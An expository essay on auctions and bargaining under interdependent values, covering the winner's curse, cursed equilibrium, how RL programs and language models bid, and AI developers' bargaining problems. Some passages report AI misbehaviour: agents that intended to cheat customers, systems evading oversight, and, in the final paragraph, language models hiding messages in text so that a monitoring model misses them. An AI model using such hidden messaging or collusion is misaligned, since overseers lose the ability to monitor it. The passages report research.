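In the auctions above, an auctioneer can keep any surplus money. Two parties who trade on their own must also balance the budget, which makes it harder to secure a fixed share of the best outcome. Dobzinski and colleagues find that if neither party's signal affects its own value, either a posted price or no trade at all secures half of the total welfare. But if the seller's signal affects the seller's own value even slightly, and the buyer's signal does not affect the buyer's own value, there are valuations for which no mechanism secures any fixed share.

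The impossibility result leaves open what share of the gains from trade a mechanism can secure. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, answer this for the simplest way of trading, in which one party names a price and the other accepts or refuses. Both parties' values are proportional to the asset's quality. Each party privately knows how much it cares about quality, and the seller also has a signal about the quality. A high price may persuade the buyer that the quality is high, so the equilibria are complicated and some are much worse than others.

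Durvasula and Roughgarden find a payoff that the seller can always secure, so they don't need to describe the equilibria. A buyer's estimate of the asset's value is never lower than it would be if the buyer knew that the seller had the most pessimistic signal. A seller with that signal can therefore charge the price that would be best if the buyer knew the signal, so in any equilibrium it does at least as well as it would if the buyer did know. If π is the probability of the most pessimistic signal, every equilibrium achieves at least π²/(4e) of the possible gains, under mild conditions on how quality and tastes are distributed. If π is ½, this is only 2.3%.

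The dependence on π² is unavoidable. Suppose quality is uniform between 0 and 1, each party values the asset at between half its quality and its full quality, and the seller learns only whether the quality is below a threshold t. In one equilibrium, buyers assume that anyone willing to sell has learned that quality is below t, and sellers who have learned otherwise refuse to sell at the resulting prices. Trade then achieves 0.75·t² of the possible gains, which is 19% if t is ½ but less than 1% if t is 0.1. Other equilibria of the same example do much better, so the bound reflects how much self-reinforcing pessimism can reduce the gains from trade, not what traders will typically achieve.

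If the buyer also has a signal, the buyer's acceptance suggests to the seller that the price was too low. The guarantee therefore shrinks further, in proportion to the probability of the buyer's most optimistic signal. The bounds assume that both parties draw the correct conclusions from each other's offers and answers.

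## Do bidders allow for what winning reveals?

Most people don't allow for what winning reveals until they have had a lot of practice, and the few language models tested didn't do so reliably either. Programs that learn by playing the same auction many thousands of times come closer. This matters for the earlier results because the equilibria of the second-price auction, the ascending auction and the posted price all require agents to draw the right conclusions from one another's behaviour.

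### How much the winner should subtract

Suppose a tract of oil is worth the same to every bidder, and each bidder's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within ε of the true value. A single estimate is then right on average, but the highest of n estimates is not. The n estimates divide the range of possible estimates, which is 2ε wide, into n + 1 gaps, each with an average width of 2ε/(n + 1). The highest estimate lies one gap below the top of the range, so on average it exceeds the true value by

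ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

If bidders with higher estimates bid more, a bidder wins only when its estimate is the highest, and the highest estimate is on average above the item's value. Since its bid matters only if it wins, a bidder should subtract this expected overestimate before it bids. If estimates are drawn uniformly within ε of a common value and ε is 10, the correction is 6 with four bidders and 7.5 with seven.

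The formula applies only when the bidder knows nothing about the value beyond the estimate. Suppose everyone also knows that the tract is worth between 20 and 30, and one of four bidders has an estimate of 38. The formula gives 32, which is more than the tract can be worth.

Bidders who skip the correction suffer the winner's curse, and how much they lose depends on the price rule. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. If everyone bids their estimate, the second-highest bid is on average one gap lower than the winner's. The table gives the winner's average profit when ε is 10.

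| Bidders | First-price, everyone bids their estimate | Second-price, everyone bids their estimate | First-price, equilibrium bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 3 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | −6 | −2 | 4 |
| 7 | −7.5 | −5 | 2.5 |

The last column uses the equilibrium bid from *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle* (Ngangoué and Schotter, 2022). Except at low estimates, this bid is close to the estimate minus the full ε. If bidders subtracted only the correction, the winner would make zero profit on average.

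Winning can be good news about an object's value. In the earlier example with v₁ = s₁ + 0.5·s₂, let the signals be uniform between 0 and 20. A bidder with a signal of 10 expects the object to be worth 15, but only 12.5 if the rival's signal is lower than its own. If the rival's signal reduced the bidder's value instead, so that v₁ = s₁ − 0.5·s₂, the expected value would rise from 5 to 7.5 on learning that the rival's signal was lower. *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation* (2026) finds that winning is also good news in a two-bidder first-price auction when the bidders are more likely to have opposed tastes than shared ones.

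### What people do

In 1983, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins to students. The students underestimated the jars' value on average, but the average winning bid exceeded it. John Kagel and Dan Levin studied the effect of group size in 1986. Winners in their experiment lost about $1.68 on average with four bidders and $3.68 with seven, according to Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*.

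Ngangoué and Schotter ran a more recent version with groups of four students and an ε of 4 or 8. The prize was a lottery ticket with a 40% or 60% chance of paying a sum that the students could only estimate. The students bid above the break-even bid 62% of the time, compared with 10% to 82% in earlier experiments of this kind. Winners lost 24 credits on average, or about $4.

Failing to correct for winning explains only a small part of that loss. If everyone had bid what their estimates implied, winners would have lost at most 0.6 · 8 · 0.6 = 2.9 credits on average. The students bid 13.6 credits more than their estimates implied. Other students, who priced the same tickets without competing for them, went only 2.4 credits too high. In a third version, the students knew the sum and had to estimate the probability instead. In theory, the bids should have been the same, but they were slightly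 below equilibrium. Some of what experimenters measure as the winner's curse therefore seems to come from competition inflating people's estimates of uncertain sums.

Cohen and Li (2026) note in *Cursed Rationalizability* that this error survives high stakes, public information and moderate experience, and fades only in bidders with very long laboratory experience. In a 1989 experiment, managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students. The experimenters concluded that the winner's curse is likely to be strongest in new markets and those where bidders come and go.

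The evidence from real auctions is mixed. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, blamed the winner's curse for the oil industry's poor returns on offshore leases in the Gulf of Mexico. But Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter found in 1988 that some bidders there did allow for it. They studied tracts next to ones where oil had already been found. Firms that owned the neighbouring tract knew more and made good profits. The other firms roughly broke even, as theory predicts if they bid cautiously against better-informed rivals.

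### Treating a rival's bid as uninformative

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's *cursed equilibrium* (2005) models this mistake. Each player correctly predicts how often the others will take each action, but ignores the link between those actions and what the others know. Cohen and Li describe a fully cursed player as one who treats interdependent values as private. This player replaces the unknown part of their value with its average given their own signal, and plays as if nobody else's behaviour could change that average. A parameter χ (chi) measures the degree of the mistake, from 0 for a player who draws the right inference to 1 for a fully cursed one.

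In the example with v₁ = s₁ + 0.5·s₂ and signals between 0 and 20, a fully cursed bidder in a second-price auction bids its signal plus 5, because the rival's signal averages 10. If both bidders are fully cursed, the one with the higher signal still wins and the outcome is efficient. If only one is fully cursed, the outcome may be inefficient. Suppose bidder 1 is fully cursed and has a signal of 16, so it bids 21. If bidder 2 has a signal of 15 and makes the efficient equilibrium bid of 1.5 times its signal, it bids 22.5 and wins, even though the object is worth 23.5 to bidder 1 and 23 to bidder 2.

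The generalized Vickrey auction does not solve this problem, even though honest reporting is an ex post equilibrium. If bidder 1 wins, it pays 1.5 times bidder 2's report. A cursed bidder 1 with a signal of 16 thinks the object is worth 21 whatever bidder 2 reports, so it wants to win only if that report is below 14. It therefore reports 14 instead of 16.

Christopher Avery and John Kagel tested bidding of this kind in 1997. Two bidders had signals x and y, drawn independently and uniformly between 1 and 4, and the object was worth x + y to both. In the symmetric equilibrium of a second-price auction, a bidder bids 2x. A fully cursed bidder bids x + 2.5, which is too much for low signals and too little for high ones. Cohen and Li report these estimates of what people actually did:

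- Inexperienced bidders bid about 1.13x + 2.64. The data are consistent with x + 2.5 but not with 2x.
- Experienced bidders bid about 1.34x + 1.99, which is nearer to 2x but still closer to the cursed bid.

A partly cursed bidder's equilibrium bid is (2 − χ)·x + 2.5χ. The estimates correspond to a χ of about 0.9 to 1 for inexperienced bidders and 0.7 to 0.8 for experienced ones.

Avery and Kagel's second treatment shows how the mistake can affect efficiency. One bidder received an extra 1 if it won, so it always valued the object more than its rival did. In equilibrium it always wins, because its rival bids cautiously. In the experiment it won only 62% to 71% of the time. It would have won 78% of the time if both bidders had been fully cursed.

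An ascending auction may help, since bidders can watch rivals drop out instead of imagining what winning would imply. In 2004, Oliver Kirchkamp and Benny Moldovanu had groups of three bid for an object whose value to each bidder depended asymmetrically on the others' signals, as in Maskin's three-buyer example. As theory predicts, an ascending auction was significantly more efficient than a sealed-bid second-price auction.

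### Too high, too low or just right

A taste for winning could also explain high bids. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman tested this in 1994 with the takeover game, the earlier lemons example in which a company is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer as to the seller. The seller's value v is now uniform between X and X + R, and a computer plays the seller and accepts any bid of at least v.

If the buyer bids b, the companies it gets are worth 0.75·(X + b) to it on average, and its best bid is 2X. A cursed buyer uses the average over all companies instead and bids 1.25X + 0.375R. Holt and Sherman chose three ranges for which this mistake has different effects:

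| Range of v | Best bid | Cursed bid | What people bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | More than the cursed bid |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | Less than the cursed bid |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | About 2.00 |

People who simply enjoyed winning would have overbid in all three cases. The errors cost little, which may have made them harder to notice. A cursed buyer earns about 0.107 per decision on average in the first two cases, compared with 0.125 for the best bid.

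People also accept bets that they should refuse. In an experiment by Ylva Søvik (2009), four states, A to D, were equally likely. Player 1 learned whether the state was one of A and B or one of C and D. Player 2 learned whether it was A, D, or one of B and C. If both accepted the bet, player 1 won 32 in A, lost 28 in B, won 20 in C and lost 16 in D, and player 2 got the opposite. Otherwise each received 1.

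No bet should take place, even though player 1's average payoff from betting is 2 for either pair of states. Player 2 will refuse in A, so a player 1 who knows that the state is A or B can only lose by accepting. Once player 1 refuses there, player 2 can only lose by accepting in B or C, and player 1 should then refuse in C or D too. A substantial share of players bet anyway, though the betting rate halved in later rounds when player 1 knew that the state was A or B. Søvik also ran a version in which a player whose bet the other refused received 0 instead of 1, so that betting had a cost. In that version, the betting rates of the three kinds of player who should have worked out that they would lose were 20 to 27 percentage points lower.

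### Must players know how others behave?

Cursed equilibrium assumes that players know from experience how often others take each action, but don't notice that their own mistake is costing them money. These assumptions are hard to reconcile, so Cohen and Li drop the first. Their "cursed rationalizability" starts with every possible action. It then repeatedly removes actions that are not best for a cursed player under any belief about the others' remaining actions, until no more can be removed.

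If we also require players to start by giving some probability to every action of the others, the procedure leaves only the cursed bid in the takeover game and in Avery and Kagel's auctions. Cursed equilibrium predicts the same bids, so these experiments do not show which theory is right. They do show that the mistake can explain the data even if players have no idea how others usually behave. This matters for one-off deals, such as the sale of a company or an oil tract, where nobody has had a chance to learn.

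In other games, cursed rationalizability allows more kinds of behaviour than cursed equilibrium. The two theories give the same highest and lowest actions in games with strategic complements, where each player wants to do more when the others do more.

Neither theory explains why people make the same mistake when they have no opponent. In 2009, Gary Charness and Dan Levin replaced the seller in the takeover game with a card, worth between 0 and 99, that the buyer turned over. People still overbid. In a version with two possible values, overbidding largely disappeared when the experimenters presented the options as a choice between lotteries. This meant buyers no longer had to work out what each bid would bring in each case. So the difficulty lies at least partly in reasoning about events that have not happened yet, as well as in reasoning about other people.

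Other researchers have extended the theory to games in which players move in turn. *The Winner's Curse in a Takeover Game with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Tan, 2025) applies one such extension, cursed sequential equilibrium, to takeovers in which both sides have private information. In the model, the size of the stakes and how unequal the parties' information is affect how much information they convey and how efficiently they trade.

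### Programs that learn by bidding

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, rewarding it for profitable bids. In *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat (2024) trained bidders against copies of themselves, including in two auctions with common values. In one, each of two bidders saw the sum of a random number common to both and another of its own, and the object was worth the average of the two sums. In equilibrium, each bidder bids two-thirds of the sum it sees. Rawat reports that the programs learned near-optimal bids in auctions with interdependent as well as private values.

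*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measures distance from equilibrium by exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to its best reply. In a first-price takeover auction with two bidders and a common value, the two best learning methods reached exploitabilities of 0.013 and 0.016 after 300,000 practice auctions, while two others ended at 0.12 and 0.50. An exact calculation, possible only for small games, reached 0.004.

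Naboulsi scored each program on its own profit minus its rival's so that standard measures for two-player contests would apply. The programs therefore learned to do well relative to the rival, and they approached a different equilibrium from that of the ordinary auction. Naboulsi computed the ordinary equilibrium separately to find how much research a bidder should do before bidding. The best amount is limited, falls as research becomes more expensive, and is smaller when the rival can also choose how much to do.

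Simpler learning programs can also end up bidding too little. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat 2023) simulated several types of these programs, with values ranging from purely private to partly shared. The number of bidders affected the seller's revenue more than the details of the learning method did. The study measured revenue, not whether winners lost money, so it does not directly test the winner's curse.

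All these programs practised on the same auction they would later play, with the same distribution of values. An agent that bids only once for a company has no such practice and has to work out by reasoning how to allow for what winning reveals.

### Language models

In a study first released in 2024 and revised in September 2026, Shah and colleagues tested general-purpose language models without any training on auctions. In the common-value auctions, the object was worth between 20 and 29, and each bidder saw an estimate that could be up to 20 too high or too low. The models bid against copies of themselves and were told to maximise expected profit in a single auction and to write a plan of at most 100 words before bidding.

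The table shows the winner's average profit when all the bidders were GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The reported p-values imply about 50 auctions for each combination of group size and price rule.

| Bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: winners who made a profit | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: winners who made a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
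| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

Losses grew with the number of bidders and were larger under first-price rules, as also happens when bidders ignore what winning reveals. But GPT-4o did bid below its estimates. If it had bid its full estimates, first-price winners would have lost 12 on average with four bidders and 15 with seven.

But the design also made a simpler mistake possible. Every value from 20 to 29 is within 20 of any estimate between 9 and 40, so such an estimate, on its own, gives no information about the value. A bidder who saw one should have expected the object to be worth 24.5, and could never have lost money by bidding 20 or less. With seven bidders, a loss of 5.55 implies that winners paid about 30 on average, more than the object could be worth. Some of GPT-4o's losses therefore came from ignoring the stated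 range of values, a separate mistake from failing to allow for what winning reveals.

Shah and colleagues also compared five models in three-bidder auctions. They measured the average distance from a theoretical benchmark, as a percentage of the benchmark's typical size. The number of common-value auctions is in brackets.

| Bidder | First-price, private values | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
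|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 27.6% | 60.0% (96) | 40.6% (92) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 24.1% | 54.1% (29) | 27.2% (29) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 27.1% | 59.5% (30) | 30.9% (30) |
| GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | 0.1% | 30.2% (30) | 14.8% (30) |
| Llama-3-8B (a small open model) | 38.2% | 53.7% (30) | 32.3% (30) |
| People, reconstructed from published results | 24.8% | 47.6% | 18.2% |

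GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly the equilibrium amount when values were private. With three bidders, the textbook formula for that amount is two-thirds of the bidder's value. The model's bids were much further from the benchmark when the value was common, where no rule that simple applies.

The 30% figure has three limitations. The common-value benchmark is based on profits instead of bids, so Shah and colleagues compare its percentages only with one another, not with those for private values. The measure also records the size of a deviation but not its direction, so it does not show that GPT-5-mini's winners lost money. Finally, the figures are noisy, and GPT-4o's fell from 60% to 39% and 43% when the experimenters changed the setting that controls how random its answers are.

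All five models deviated more under first-price than second-price rules, as people do. This agreement is weak evidence that the models reason like people, because any bidder who overbids pays the full excess under first-price rules but only part of it under second-price rules.

A second study, *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* (ICLR 2026), had ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid in common-value auctions against simulated human bidders. Both models lowered their bids somewhat but still suffered the winner's curse when their estimates were high. When their estimates were low, they made little allowance for the chance that these were too low. Showing them the results of earlier auctions reduced the curse. In Shah and colleagues' private-value auctions, by contrast, GPT-4o did not improve over 15 rounds with feedback.

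The same study found that the equilibrium bid may not be the best reply to a language model that bids aggressively. The usual advice assumes that rivals allow for what winning reveals. If they don't, an informed bidder also has to account for their overbidding, and may do best to let them win.

The newest model that Shah and colleagues tested dates from August 2025. No one appears to have published a test of a more recent model in a common-value auction, so we don't know whether current models allow for what winning reveals.

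## How often do AI systems and their developers bargain under interdependent values?

Nobody appears to have measured this. In the closest study, *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) simulated auctions in which AI models bid for the right to answer a user's prompt, using 110 models and more than 30,000 prompts. A model's value for a prompt was its estimated chance of answering correctly minus the cost of running it. The models' values were correlated, largely because some prompts are easier than others. Once the bidders knew the prompt, their values were only weakly related, and a first-price auction achieved about 99% of the best possible total value.

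These values are correlated but private. Each simulated model knew its own chance of success, so learning a rival's chance would have helped it decide how hard to compete without changing what the prompt was worth to it. Values would be interdependent if a model were unsure whether it could answer and a rival had useful evidence, perhaps from trying a similar prompt. Trivedi and colleagues note that simple auctions can perform poorly in that case.

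### Five tests

Without measurements, we can only judge case by case. Five questions connect a case to the earlier results:

1. Would learning the other side's information change what an outcome is worth to you? If not, values are private and a VCG mechanism is efficient.
2. Does that information have more than one relevant dimension? If not, an efficient mechanism exists under single crossing.
3. Is it independent of your own information? If not, bets on matching reports may reveal it.
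4. Can anyone measure the payoffs afterwards? If so, later payments can correct the incentives.
5. Can the other side prove what it knows? If so, it has fewer lies available.

The 2001 theorem applies directly to a case if the answers are yes, yes, yes, no and no. The table gives a judgement for each of five cases.

| Case | Changes your value? | Several dimensions? | Independent? | Measurable later? | Provable? |
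|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing computing time | Only if the rival's use affects you | Yes, if it does | Mostly | Use yes, harm hardly | Partly |
| Buying data or a model | Yes, for the buyer | Often | Mostly | Often | Often, by testing |
| A joint project with a risk of failure | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, if failures are traceable | Partly |
| An agreement to slow down | Yes | Yes | Partly | Hardly | Partly |
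| A dispute between armed sides | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Only by fighting | Partly, at a risk |

Four of the five cases are interdependent, usually with several dimensions. Most of them also offer at least a partial way round the theorem.

### Computing time

Suppose two developers share a computing cluster and must decide who gets it this week. Using it is worth 10 to developer 1. If developer 2 would use it for unrelated work, nothing developer 2 knows can change that value, so values are private.

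Bargaining with private values can look interdependent because information about the other side changes how people bargain. The agents in *Who Should Know What?* had private values. In one double auction setting, three buyers and three sellers named their prices at the same time. When agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 learned everyone's exact values instead of only their ranking, the gains from trade fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum. Each agent valued the goods the same as before, but the agents demanded prices that blocked profitable trades.

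Developers' values for computing time become interdependent if one developer's use harms another and only the first knows by how much. Suppose developer 1 values a cluster at between 4 and 12, and developer 2 would earn 12 by using it to train a model. If the model serves a new market, developer 2 should get the cluster. If 8 of the 12 would come from developer 1's existing customers, the net gain is only 4, and developer 1 should get it. Developer 2 would bid 12 either way, so its bid does not reveal which model it plans to train. Government licensing raised the same problem, since firms with equal profits could have different effects on consumers.

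Resale has a similar effect. If the winner can sell its time to others, each side's forecast of future demand matters to both.

### Data and models of unknown quality

A buyer's value for a dataset depends on what the seller knows about its errors, so values are interdependent. This does not necessarily create a market for lemons, because the seller keeps a copy of the data. The owner of a good used car loses more by selling it than the owner of a bad one, so low prices can drive good cars out of the market. If a data seller loses nothing by sharing, whatever the data's quality, owners of good data will also accept a low price and stay in the market. The lemons problem returns if good data gives its owner an advantage that sharing would remove.

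Durvasula and Roughgarden give an example of the resulting loss when the seller names the price. An asset has quality 1 or 2 with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. Each party values the asset at its quality times a private taste, which is uniform between 0 and 1. A seller with a good asset would like to signal its quality with a high price, but a seller with a bad asset and a strong taste for it could ask for the same price. The signal is credible only if the price is too high for this imitation to be profitable. In one equilibrium, every seller who values the asset between 1 and about 1.91 therefore asks for about 1.96. They would sell more often at a lower price, but buyers would doubt the quality. Trade achieves two-thirds of the possible gains in this equilibrium and less in some others.

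This case has the most promising remedies of the five. Buyers can test a model through an interface before getting a copy, and can pay according to how much they use the model or earn from it. Both remedies work best for ordinary quality, such as accuracy on the buyer's tasks. A defect that appears only in rare situations may escape the tests and not affect earnings until much later.

### A joint project that might fail

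Suppose two developers consider building a system together, and a failure would cost each of them 100. Each knows what a working system would be worth to it, and how likely its own component is to cause a failure. The total risk is the sum of the two. Developer 2 values the system at 20, and its component carries a risk of 10%. Developer 1's signal could be either of these:

| Developer 1's signal | Developer 1's expected payoff | Developer 2's expected payoff | Total |
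|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 30, risk 10% | 30 − 20 = 10 | 20 − 20 = 0 | 10 |
| Worth 50, risk 30% | 50 − 40 = 10 | 20 − 40 = −20 | −10 |

Developer 1 counts only its own loss from a failure, so it is equally keen to go ahead in both cases. But only the first project is worth doing once developer 2's loss is included. This conflict is behind the 2001 theorem.

Liability can remove the conflict. Suppose that after a failure, investigators can tell which component caused it, and that component's maker must compensate the other side. Developer 1 then loses 200 if its own component fails and nothing if developer 2's does. Its expected payoff is 30 − 20 = 10 with the first signal and 50 − 60 = −10 with the second, so it wants to go ahead only when that is efficient. Each side's payoff now depends only on its own signal, so values are private.

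This works like the two-stage payments discussed earlier, except that nobody has to report a payoff, because a failure is public. It does not work if investigators cannot trace the cause or if the damage exceeds what the maker can pay.

### An agreement to slow down

Two AI developers negotiating a slowdown each know their own progress and safety results. A developer's progress is bad news for its rival because it makes the rival more likely to lose the race. Safety results can affect both sides in the same way. If developer 1 finds that a common training method produces systems that evade oversight, developer 2 has reason to worry about its own systems. As in the joint project, the two kinds of information can push a developer's decision in opposite directions, so a developer with a lot to gain and alarming safety results may be exactly as willing to continue as one with less to gain and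 reassuring results.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which two states try to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a research capability, drawn independently from the same range, and gives up one unit of performance for each unit of safety it chooses. The better performer is more likely to win. The winner deploys the technology, and the winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A disaster is equally bad for both states. Enmity is how much each state prefers winning to a safe win by its rival.

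Suppose the better performer always wins, a rival's safe win is worth half as much as one's own, and capabilities are uniform between 0 and 3. The model then implies these risks:

| What the states know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither knows any capability, even its own | 0% |
| Each knows only its own | 8% |
| Both know both | 16% |

When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. If the leader is ahead by only 0.1, it cuts its safety level to 0.2 to stay in front, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.4 the chance is 20%, and with a lead of 0.5 or more it is zero. If luck plays a larger part in who wins, a state gains less by reducing safety, and public information becomes safer than private information.

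Values are therefore interdependent in the race, because a rival's capability affects what a state should do. Disclosing capabilities can be harmful if the two sides have no agreement on what to do next. But the model does not include negotiations, and each state's private information is a single number, so it does not show whether an efficient agreement is possible.

*The IAEA Solution* considers an agreement in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap. The parties would therefore need to know the gap, and each may have reasons to misstate its own position. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that in 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The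 US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly expanded its missile programme. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Later payments are little help here, because a lost lead is hard to price and after a serious disaster there may be nobody able to pay. Proof is more promising for safety results, because outside evaluators can repeat a test. Progress is harder to prove safely, since the evidence may show a rival how to catch up.

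### A dispute in which each side knows its own strength

As in the earlier examples of war, a side's strength affects what its opponent can expect from fighting, but its costs usually do not. So each side's information has at least two dimensions.

The main obstacle here, however, is getting both sides to participate, not the 2001 theorem. If fighting only destroys value and both sides value the disputed thing equally, peace is efficient whatever their strengths, so a mechanism can choose the right outcome without learning who is stronger. But the two sides may still refuse to take part, as in the earlier example of two states whose minimum demands added up to more than the territory.

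In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, Clifton (2020) points out that Fey and Ramsay's model of crisis bargaining makes strong assumptions. In the model, both sides know the costs of war, have the same beliefs about how likely each level of strength is, and agree on how strength determines the chance of winning. Clifton thinks that costs are likely to be private and that it may be especially unrealistic to assume shared beliefs about them. If the sides disagree about these matters, they may first have to bargain over whose estimates to use.

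Clifton discusses a simulated war as one remedy. Suppose two countries dispute an indivisible territory worth 1 to each. Country 1 would win a war 60% of the time, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, so fighting is worth 0.5 to country 1 and 0.3 to country 2. If both trust a simulator that gives the same odds, they can instead award the territory by a lottery with those odds, which is worth 0.6 to country 1 and 0.4 to country 2. But the simulator needs accurate information about each side's strength, which brings back the original problem. Clifton suggests that a trusted third party could estimate the odds from public data.

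In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that failures of information are especially likely in a conflict between humans and AI systems with broadly human capabilities. AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret, which makes strength hard to prove. Humans and AI systems also analyse information differently, so they could expect different results from a war even if they had the same facts.

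More capable AI may not solve these problems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that bargaining fails under private information because each side risks a refusal in order to get better terms, not because either side lacks ability. It describes features specific to AI as more promising, such as code that others can read, which might let agents disclose information conditionally.

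### What experiments with AI agents assume

Most AI bargaining experiments use private values, so they don't test any of this directly. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five language models haggle over groceries in 320 trials each. Despite the title, no information about quality was hidden. The experimenters drew the buyer's highest acceptable price and the seller's lowest independently, from non-overlapping ranges. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00.

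A price of $2.10 would therefore have been acceptable to every pair, and the agents reached a deal in at least 97.5% of trials. This is weak evidence of how they would do in harder cases, where the parties don't know whether they should trade at all.

When only one side knew both sides' limits, it misled the other but still got the worse deal. Uninformed buyers captured 58% to 70% of the gains and uninformed sellers 62% to 68%, apparently because they opened with ambitious demands and the informed side conceded. Training a small model to maximise its own profit made it bargain harder and less honestly.

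The uninformed side's advantage may not carry over to interdependent values. A buyer who pushes down the price of a used car is more likely to get a bad one, whereas a buyer of rice gets the same rice at a lower price. Lies could also do more damage, because they could change what the other side believes the object is worth.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents from three companies' model families. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether average demand was 80 units or 40. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible gains, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest models never did.

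The buyer's information affects the efficient quantity here, but values are still private because the seller's payoff is the payment minus 30 for each unit, whatever the demand. Charging the buyer 30 per unit plus a fixed fee would therefore lead it to order the efficient quantity without revealing anything. Values would become interdependent if the seller had to take back unsold goods.

Other studies make similar assumptions. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) states that its hidden price limits are equivalent to private values. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a supplier privileged information about the purchaser's bargaining position, which affects the price the supplier can get.

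One exception is the common-value auctions in which Shah and colleagues found a winner's curse. Another is the study of expert services described earlier, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. Each customer's problem was big or small with equal probability. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small one. A solution was worth 10 to the customer, so the cheap treatment was worth 10 or nothing, depending on the size of the problem, which the expert knew.

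An efficient arrangement exists in theory. If customers can see which treatment they get, the expert can charge 3 for the cheap one and 7 for the expensive one. It then earns 1 either way and has no reason to lie, like Bob when the house was worth 10 to him in any condition. But the agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, did not reach this arrangement. In markets that met only once, experts told to maximise their own payoff charged 5 and 9 on average. They would have made a profit of 3 from either treatment, but they mostly intended to cheat anyway, and no customers came. Experts with no stated goal charged 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable. All the customers came, although they should have expected to get the cheap treatment every time and to gain only 1, less than the 1.6 they could have had by staying out.

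Over repeated rounds, letting customers see the treatment raised efficiency from 13% to 34% in comparable experiments with people, but lowered it from 47% to 9% with GPT-5.1 experts that had no stated goal. Making experts liable for solving the problem worked much better, and every customer took part.

The theorem does not rule out efficient implementation in this market, because the expert's information is a single fact and the expert's costs do not depend on it. The losses came from how the agents behaved. No experiment described here gave agents multidimensional information that affected one another's values, so none shows how AI agents would perform where the theorem applies.

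### Do similar AI systems have overlapping information?

The evidence suggests that AI systems that learned from similar data reach similar conclusions under some instructions but not others. When they do, bets on matching reports could reveal what they know. In *Beyond Independent Values* (2026), language models bid for advertising space on behalf of competing brands. Within a query, the only information they shared was a signal of demand. Their bids had a correlation of 0.78 when they judged the conversation for themselves and 0.06 when instructed to calculate, although the queries and demand signals were the same.

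This is a problem for designing such bets. The earlier bet, with a reward of 2 and a charge of 8, suits signals that match 80% of the time. If a change of instructions reduced the match rate to 50%, honest agents would lose 3 on average and refuse to take part.

Similar training also creates overlap mainly in general knowledge. The facts that matter most in the five cases are a developer's unpublished safety results, its progress, the defects in its data and its plans for a cluster. An AI system learns these from its own developer or client, and a rival's system has no access to them, however similar its training. Overlap in such facts is more likely when both sides study the same thing, for example when two developers test the same training method and find the same flaw.

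Where the systems' information does overlap, similar training may also help them collude on matching bets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which language models hid messages in ordinary text while another model monitored them. GPT-4 did so undetected 26% of the time, and models succeeded significantly more often when they shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked.
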